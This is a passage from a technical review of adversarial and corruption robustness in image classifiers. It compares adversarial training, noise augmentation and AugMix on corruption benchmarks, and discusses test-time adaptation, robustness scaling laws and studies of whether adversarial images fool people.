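Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes networks robust to random noise, but that training on random noise does not make them robust to adversarial examples. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on random perturbations yields near-zero worst-case robustness. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Multiplying clean accuracy by noise robustness gives 81% for the PGD-trained network and 78% for the noise-trained one, so the two are close over all test images. Under lighter noise, the noise-trained network is well ahead.

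The flat-boundary formula explains why improving adversarial robustness would help accuracy in noise much more than the reverse. A network whose nearest errors are more than 0.5 from the input makes almost no errors in noise with σ = 0.1, but a network can be 99% accurate in that noise with errors only 0.23 away. Good accuracy in noise is thus a weaker requirement than good adversarial robustness, even where both depend on the same boundary.

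*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives another argument for treating the two kinds of error as separate weaknesses. In its experiments, narrowing one layer of a vision transformer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.2% to 50.2% and also lowered clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low throughout. This is weak evidence because adversarial robustness started near zero and had almost no room to fall.

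The results support a narrower claim than Ford and colleagues make. For natural images and noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, noise errors and adversarial errors usually lie in the same region, behind the same nearly flat boundary. Errors caused by fog, contrast changes and shifts have no such connection to adversarial errors, and a network can improve on attacks while getting worse on these perturbations.

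### Accuracy in noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues also propose testing adversarial defences by measuring accuracy in noise. A defence that moves the decision boundary away from clean images should usually reduce errors in noise as well. Measuring these errors requires no attack, so a weak attack cannot inflate the result.

Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues and others had already broken. These included JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, moving pixels at random, a trained denoiser, and random resizing and padding. None of them improved accuracy in the noise, while a network trained on noise with σ = 0.4 did much better. This test would have given the developers reason to suspect that their defences only hid the gradient.

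Checking whether a defence also improves accuracy in noise can mislead in both directions. The check would reject the adversarially trained digit network, which really is robust to small changes. It would also pass the noise-trained networks in *PRBench*, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduces to zero. A defence for photographs that doesn't improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect, but one that does must still be tested with a strong attack.

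## Does training against one kind of change help against the others?

Training on one kind of change usually helps against similar changes and can hurt accuracy on dissimilar ones. Adversarial training greatly raises accuracy under small attacks and often helps with noise and blur, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the trained network does badly on fog and low contrast. Training on random noise lowers clean accuracy very little, but a strong attack can still fool the network.

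### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, lowers the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

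Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a useful network, so PGD stands in for it. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights. A leading recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

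The attack has to run again in every round, because the network soon learns to resist old perturbations. With ten PGD steps, a round takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Many recipes use a variant called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and altered images. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty, so a developer can trade clean accuracy for robustness.

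### Noise augmentation

Noise augmentation replaces the worst change with an average over random ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Training with Gaussian noise adds fresh noise to each image and clips pixel values to the valid range, which takes almost no extra computation. The details of the setup matter, though. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 from scratch and drew a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained ResNet-50, left half of each batch clean and used a single σ. Their best σ was about 0.5, stronger than the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

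On the published ImageNet-C files, the first procedure raised average accuracy from 38.8% to 42.7% and the second from 39.2% to 49.4%. The choice of network does not fully explain the difference, because with Inception v3, Rusak and colleagues' procedure beat the earlier version on every corruption except elastic distortion, fog and brightness.

### Why training on the worst case has a different effect

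The invented cat-and-dog classifier from the discussion of non-robust features can show why the two procedures lead to different networks. Suppose it has 20 faint features instead of one. The strong feature still averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each faint feature averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.0125. The attacker can change every feature by 0.1, and the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

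The best weights are still each feature's mean divided by its variance, which gives 8 and 320 on clean data. Noise adds 0.01 to every variance, so noise augmentation brings the weights to 6.9 and 4.9. Under attack, a faint feature averages −0.05 for cats, which points to the wrong class, so adversarial training gives it a weight of zero. The accuracies in per cent are:

| Training | Clean | In noise | Under attack |
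|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Noise augmentation | 100.0 | 99.8 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training | 97.7 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The noise-trained classifier still uses the faint features because random errors in 20 of them mostly cancel, but an attacker can shift all 20 in the same direction. The adversarially trained classifier resists the attack by giving up information that is useful on clean images. Real networks show a similar pattern, except that adversarial training often improves their accuracy on noisy images.

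### What each kind of training protects against

Rusak and colleagues made the most complete comparison, testing ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent, averaged over the corruptions in each group. The last column gives accuracy under an l-infinity attack that can change each pixel value by at most 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Under attack |
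|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 18.1 |
| Adversarial examples | 60.5 | 17.3 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 40.7 | 58.5 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 28.1 |
| Learned noise | 76.0 | 65.0 | 41.8 | 49.0 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | – |

Learned noise lies between average-case and worst-case perturbations. A small second network learns the distribution of random noise that most often fools the classifier, while the classifier trains against that noise. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it cannot form a pattern aimed at one image. Training with learned noise protected against random noise better than Gaussian training did, but hardly changed accuracy on adversarial examples.

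Ford and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C with a Wide ResNet. They left Gaussian noise out of the noise group because one of the networks had been trained on it. The next table shows their figures, averaged in the same way.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 74.6 | 89.2 | 82.1 | 76.3 |
| Adversarial examples | 77.8 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
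| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

The two studies found opposite effects of adversarial training, which raised average accuracy under corruption by about five points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by ten on ImageNet. The loss of clean accuracy, about 16 points on ImageNet and roughly half that on CIFAR-10, explains part of the difference. The ResNet-50 was also trained with a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. But a ResNet-152 that another group had trained adversarially scored 35.0% on ImageNet-C, against 45.0% for the ordinary version, so the drop is not confined to one network.

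In both studies, adversarial training reduced accuracy under fog and low contrast. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network trailed the ordinary one by eight points at the mildest level of reduced contrast, about as much as its loss of clean accuracy would explain, but by 30 points at the strongest (55.3% against 85.7%). On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 5.8% in fog and 7.8% under low contrast, compared with 45.8% and 39.1% for the ordinary one. Excluding these two corruptions, adversarial training would raise accuracy by eight points on CIFAR-10 and lower it by six on ImageNet.

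Most of the benefit for blur on CIFAR-10 comes from glass blur, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2%. Accuracy on defocus and motion blur fell slightly.

Noise training also lowers accuracy in fog and under reduced contrast, and more noise lowers it further. On CIFAR-10, raising the upper limit of σ from 0.1 to 0.4 cut accuracy under reduced contrast from 58.9% to 41.5%, and average accuracy over all corruptions fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's. Rusak and colleagues saw almost no harm on ImageNet, where their noise-trained network lost two points in fog and none under low contrast. They used the compressed files, where Ford and colleagues also found much less harm.

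On handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered average accuracy on corrupted images from 86.9% to 75.6%, according to Rusak and colleagues. The largest drop was on brightened images, from 88% to 27%. This may be because the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues seems to apply a brightness threshold, and brightening an image would push the blank background over it.

### The frequency account

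In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by how finely each change varies across the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly, as from a bright sky to a dark field, and high-frequency waves alternate every few pixels, as in fur or gravel. Yin and colleagues found that noise augmentation and adversarial training both improve accuracy on mostly high-frequency corruptions and reduce it on mostly low-frequency ones.

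Natural photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, which carry coarse patterns, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. If a photograph has a strength of 100 at its lowest frequencies and 2 at its highest, noise with a strength of about 10 barely changes the coarse patterns but is five times as strong as the finest detail. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns.

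Such a network should cope well with blur and pixelation, which mostly remove fine detail. Fog adds a smooth, cloud-like pattern that disturbs the coarse waves the network now relies on. Reducing contrast shrinks every wave in proportion, so it changes the strong, coarse ones most. Noise training probably also makes the network ignore faint variations, and all the variations in a low-contrast picture are faint.

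The account fits most of the CIFAR-10 results. Noise training with σ up to 0.1 raised accuracy under pixelation from 74.0% to 89.0% and under JPEG compression from 77.2% to 90.0%, while accuracy in fog fell from 90.4% to 71.5%. The blur results fit less well. Noise training improved accuracy under glass blur by 28 points but lowered it under the four other kinds, by almost ten points for motion blur. On ImageNet, noise training improved accuracy under all four kinds of blur tested, so ignoring fine detail may reduce accuracy more in tiny images, where a few pixels can make up an animal's head.

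If each kind of training favours one band of frequencies, training on more varied changes should reduce the trade-off. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a set of image edits that other researchers had chosen to raise clean accuracy, and it gave the best results on CIFAR-10-C at the time.

### Mixed image transformations

AugMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues, puts this into practice. For each training photograph, it applies a few short chains of random edits, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of brightness levels. It blends the results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original. An extra loss term encourages the network to make similar predictions for the original and two such mixtures. In the ImageNet table above, AugMix is the only method that raised clean accuracy, and it did better than noise training on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

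Later methods similarly mix artistic styles, positions or frequencies. Yang and colleagues compared three simple augmentations on ResNet-50. TrivialAugment applies one random edit of random strength to each image, and Mixup blends two photographs and their labels. The table gives clean accuracy (%) and mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) for the original corruptions, for ImageNet-C-bar, which was designed to differ from them, and for the 3D set.

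| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, C-bar | mCE, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |

All three methods helped on every set without lowering clean accuracy, but TrivialAugment was the best of the three on ImageNet-C and the worst on C-bar. This fits Mintun, Kirillov and Xie's finding that an augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it. Rusak and colleagues make a similar point about AugMix. Its developers left out contrast and brightness edits to keep the training changes separate from the test, but one of the remaining edits, which reduces the number of brightness levels, produces images that look much like JPEG damage.

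Resemblance also explains other results from Laugros and colleagues, who give a score of 1 when a perturbation causes no loss of accuracy. Training on Gaussian noise raised the score for salt-and-pepper noise from 0.79 to 0.98, and training on defocus blur raised the score for glass blur from 0.74 to 0.98. Training protected networks much less against perturbations from other families. A network trained on nine varied perturbations, none of them Gaussian noise, scored 0.83 on Gaussian noise, only slightly above the ordinary network's 0.81.

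Even among types of noise, whether training on one helps against another depends on how the network is trained. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of noise did no better on others. Rusak and colleagues point out that those networks were trained on far stronger noise. When they trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions, its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 29% to 55%.

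### Adapting to corrupted images after training

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to the corruption in the images it receives, without labels and usually without the original training images. The simplest version changes only the normalisation layers. In many networks, these layers subtract a stored average from each channel of numbers and divide by a stored standard deviation, both measured during training. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, a clean value of 0.7 becomes 1. Suppose fog raises the channel's average to 0.8, lowers its standard deviation to 0.1 and changes the value for the same part of the object to 0.9. With the stored figures, the layer outputs 2 instead of the 1 that later layers were trained on. Recomputing both figures from the foggy images gives 1 again.

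Other methods also adjust weights. TENT, which Wang and other researchers published in 2021, lowers the entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Lowering entropy therefore makes the network more confident in the class it already rates most likely. This helps if most of the predictions are right, but it also reinforces the wrong ones.

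*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for adapting a deployed network to conditions that keep changing, such as when a car drives from snow into rain and then into darkness. According to the review, adaptation can fail because errors accumulate as the network learns from its own wrong predictions, or because the network gradually forgets what it knew before deployment.

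CoTTA, a widely used method from 2022, guards against both. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns from each batch and a teacher that supplies the labels. The teacher changes slowly:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

After 1,000 batches, the original weights still make up about 37% of the teacher. When the original network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies. It also occasionally resets some of the student's weights to their original values. Keeping two networks uses more memory and computing time. A sudden, severe corruption can still mislead the teacher, and the student then learns its errors.

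Adaptation works best with large batches of images that share the same corruption, because a few images give a poor estimate of the new average. It does not defend against adversarial attacks, because an attacker who knows the adapted weights can still run PGD on the model.

### Budgets of different shapes

Adversarial training against one kind of change does not guarantee protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, for one simple task, a model robust to l-infinity changes cannot also be robust to l1 changes, which are limited by the total size of the changes to individual values.

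Each input has a label of +1 or −1. One strong value equals the label, and each of 3,000 faint values is random, with an average of 0.05 times the label. The sign of the faint values' sum matches the label 99.7% of the time.

Suppose an input labelled +1 has a strong value of +1 and faint values that average +0.05, and an input labelled −1 has a strong value of −1 and faint values that average −0.05. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower every faint value of the first input by 0.1. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise the strong value of the second input from −1 to +1. Both altered inputs then have a strong value of +1 and faint values that average −0.05. They are statistically identical but have different labels, so no classifier can be right about both.

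Networks show similar failures on photographs, which are more complex. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each network, accuracy was below random guessing, even for networks that did better on average. That result depends on the strengths chosen, since any network fails if the attack is strong enough. In Talluri's own test of leading CIFAR-10 networks under several kinds of attack, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below the average.

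### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. The table also gives the most robust model for each test, with its accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

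| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy lost (points) | Best model, clean (%) | Best model, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 75.1 | 44.8 |

These losses are approximate. For about half of the models, nobody had published the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design, so the comparison uses a related network. Counting only exact matches lowers the loss on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points. Other choices probably make the losses look too small. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity budget trained on extra data, while many of the reference figures come from older papers with simpler training. Compared with the best ordinary model of any design, the average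 loss is between 7.7 and 29.5 points.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary ImageNet models has narrowed over time. The average for robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. The comparison includes no robust models published after 2024.

Combining two networks can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity budget, about 95.2%.

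### Scaling laws and the best robust accuracy

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen largely through bigger networks and more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generate millions more with diffusion models. The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, cited above for the cost of PGD training, measured how much each ingredient contributes. Its researchers trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test images:

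$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, E and the two exponents come from the fit, and B and E grow as the generated images become less realistic. Enlarging the network shrinks only the first term and adding images shrinks only the second, so the best use of more computation is to increase both at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the network should have about nine times as many parameters and train on about 11 times as many images.

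By this standard, the previous record network was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, almost one point more than the previous record network, which had 267 million. The largest network in the study, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training.

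The 75.3% in the table above came from adding a step called MeanSparse to that network after training. In each channel, MeanSparse replaces values close to the average with the average, which removes the small deviations that small perturbations often cause.

The term E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Even with perfectly realistic generated images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to the ceiling the researchers estimated for people. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. That many operations would take 25,000 graphics processors from 2024 about 3,000 years.

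That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and the position of the plateau is much less certain than the slow progress before it. The fit also covers only one family of networks, one small dataset and one adversarial training recipe. A more efficient recipe would change the constants, and the study's own gains from rebalancing network size and data show that the recipes of the time were not yet efficient. Higher image quality would also help, because it lowers both the second term and the loss that remains at unlimited scale.

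## Are people fooled by the same changes?

When a network gives a changed image a label other than the original, it makes an error only if the image still shows its original class. The best available test is whether people still see that class. Researchers usually skip this test when they measure robustness and assume that the original label holds. If people misread the changed image, it may no longer have a right answer, but if they read it correctly, it still contains enough information for a better network to do so too.

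### Noise and blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 online participants to tell apart ten dog breeds. They first studied 250 labelled photographs, which they could consult again during the test, and they had unlimited time for each test picture. Some test pictures were blurred and others had Gaussian noise with σ between 0.16 and 0.78, up to twice the strongest noise in ImageNet-C.

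The participants were 92.9% accurate on clean photographs, about the same as VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. They were much more accurate than the networks on noisy and blurred photographs, even when the networks had trained further on the same distortion. Blur hurt people more than noise did, while noise hurt the networks more. The procedure may have favoured people slightly. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion and returned in a milder form only after a wrong answer, so a person could try a new guess each time. The networks without the extra training tended to give the same one or two answers to every heavily distorted picture.

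People with unlimited time can also move their eyes and reconsider, while these networks process a picture in a single pass. Dodge and Karam therefore ran a laboratory version, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), in which eight people saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds. The categories were easy, such as butterfly and elephant, and accuracy on clean pictures was 99.3%. On distorted pictures, people again did far better than networks trained on clean pictures. Training on distorted pictures brought the networks close to people except at the strongest levels of distortion.

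*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks on 12 types of image change, collecting 82,880 answers from people. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt processing in the brain. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. People and the networks did about equally well on pictures without colour. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

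Networks could beat people on distortions included in their training, but this skill did not carry over to other distortions, even after training on eight at once. When the researchers left one type of noise out of training, accuracy on that type was 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it and about 6% for guessing. The human observers coped with the distortions, though they had never seen many of them before the experiment.

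By 2021 the best networks had caught up with people in accuracy. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 observers on 17 sets of altered pictures, again shown for 200 milliseconds. The best networks were more accurate than the observers on 12 sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation. People were more accurate on blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The number of training images mattered most. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on about one million.

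These results are for a single glance, and people may do better with more time. Newer models can still fail on noise that doesn't fool people, as in the 2026 tests that combined pictures with sound and text.

### Which pictures people and networks miss

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. To measure this, the 2021 study used error consistency, also called Cohen's kappa. Let $o$ be the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $e$ the share expected if their errors were unrelated:

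$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of the pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement $e$ is 0.68. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. κ would be 1 if they missed exactly the same pictures.

Networks resembled one another much more than they resembled people. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which has a very different design. Between two ResNet-50s trained on different versions of ImageNet, κ was only 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts.

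On the 12 test sets where networks had overtaken people, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, higher accuracy correlated almost perfectly with more human-like errors. CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with captions, came closest to people among the networks trained on large datasets. Networks had therefore caught up with people's accuracy at a glance on most of these tests, but they missed the same pictures as people on only some of them.

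### Adversarial images at a glance

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images imply other errors near the original image. This should also hold for people, since they misread some noisy images too. The argument does not imply that the same changes fool both networks and people. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so experiments have to test whether changes designed to fool networks also fool people.

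Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once. They added a first layer that, like the eye, blurs the picture more strongly away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to see. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two classes. Each perturbation pushed the picture towards the wrong class.

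A visible perturbation might cause errors just by lowering the quality of the picture. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that had not been used to compute the perturbation, while the upright version succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases. The table shows how many people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on each type of comparison picture.

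| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In a separate test, neither of the answers people could choose was correct. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer cat or dog. They chose the attacker's target class more than half of the time in all three groups, so the perturbation did more than degrade the picture.

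*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the upright perturbation raised the error rate by four to nine percentage points over the upside-down one. When the cat and dog test was repeated without a time limit, people still made slightly more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5%) than with the upside-down one (8.9%). Part of the effect may therefore come from a large perturbation hiding the details that distinguish cats from dogs.

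People without a time limit generally named these pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may protect people. They also say people may be vulnerable to other perturbations that attacks on networks without such connections do not find.

### Forced choices between perturbed images

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for an influence of much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, with unlimited viewing. A participant saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so only the perturbations could consistently guide the choice. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

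- Both versions showed the named class, such as a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident.
- The photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards the named class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right.
- The photograph again showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards the named class and the other towards a third class, and the question alternated between the two classes.

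The three designs compensate for one another's weaknesses. In the first, people might just prefer the sharper picture, and in the second, they might respond to how distorted the picture looks. Neither habit explains the results of the third, where people's preferred picture changed with the question. The third design's weakness is that the question is odd, since people may have to choose which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

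Averaged over the four sizes, people chose the picture that networks favoured three to seven percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation. In the third experiment, at two brightness steps, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time.

The effect is reliable across large groups, but participants rarely mistook one object for another when they had to name single pictures, even at 16 steps. The experiments show that some of the patterns networks use also influence people, weakly and in the same direction. People also chose perturbations computed on a vision transformer over those computed on a convolutional network 60 to 63% of the time. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and participants tended to choose the picture whose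 perturbation had the stronger edges.

Psychologists have also asked whether people can guess the label that a network gives to an adversarial or meaningless image. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can do this for pictures ranging from television static to photographs of 3D objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement between people and networks was weak. Participants appeared to make educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and the few labels on offer. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels. Neither study shows that people are fooled, because guessing a network's label for an image is different from seeing that object in it.

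### Attack images that lose their label

The pictures in these experiments came mostly from attacks on ordinary networks. An attack on a robust network has to change the picture in ways that matter more to people, and it sometimes changes the class they see.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested people on CIFAR-10 images attacked with the usual budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the study's best network got wrong, then labelled the clean versions. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images. The study estimated human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images at 90.46%, assuming that people would be right on the 7,371 that the network classified correctly. That implies about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 that the network got wrong.

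GPT-4, which rated the images alongside three people, was right on 44% of the difficult ones. The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person named it with high confidence. For 39% of the 727 images that failed this test, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in an image labeled "horse".

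Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The network's gain was partly automatic, because the check covered only images it had got wrong. The estimate for people is rough because it comes from only three raters from one team, who labelled images designed to fool the network. An attack aimed at people would probably lower their accuracy further.

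Invalid images do not excuse the failures of ordinary networks, since people still recognise most of the attacked images that fool them.

### Do robust classifiers see as people do?

If attacks on robust networks can change what people see, those networks might have learned categories more like people's. Geirhos and colleagues found some evidence for this by testing networks on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People usually name the shape in these pictures, and networks chose it more often the more strongly they had been trained on adversarial examples. But stronger adversarial training also made networks worse on random distortions, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

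*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers on pictures designed to make them disagree. A program searched the inputs of an image generator until one classifier confidently predicted one class, such as lion, and another predicted a different one, such as race car. Sixty people chose between the two classes with no time limit, and each of the 1,008 pictures was judged by ten of them. The table gives each classifier's robust accuracy and how often it predicted an individual person's choice on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

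| Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Agreement with individual people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 49.3 |

All four figures are close to chance. The majority vote of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near chance even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer and on answers that people marked as certain.

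The average of the four figures had to be close to 50%. On every picture the two classifiers disagree about the two classes on offer, so each person's answer matches exactly one of them. No classifier stood out, which is informative because Reznik and colleagues found in a simulation that a classifier whose probabilities matched people's choices would have reached 85.5% to 87.9%, and the others would have scored lower.

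Seventeen other robust models that were not used in the search provide a fairer comparison. On average, a model agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Two of the models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so the models did not share one set of answers that differed from people's.

The pictures were still chosen to make robust classifiers disagree with each other, not to make people disagree. This probably widens the gap, and the percentages do not apply to ordinary photographs. The results do not contradict the models' robust accuracy, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and these generated pictures are farther away. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people.

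Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers built from image generators may do better. They cite 2024 work by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos in which such classifiers had near-human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and made errors much like people's. Nobody has yet tested them on ImageNet pictures designed to make classifiers disagree.
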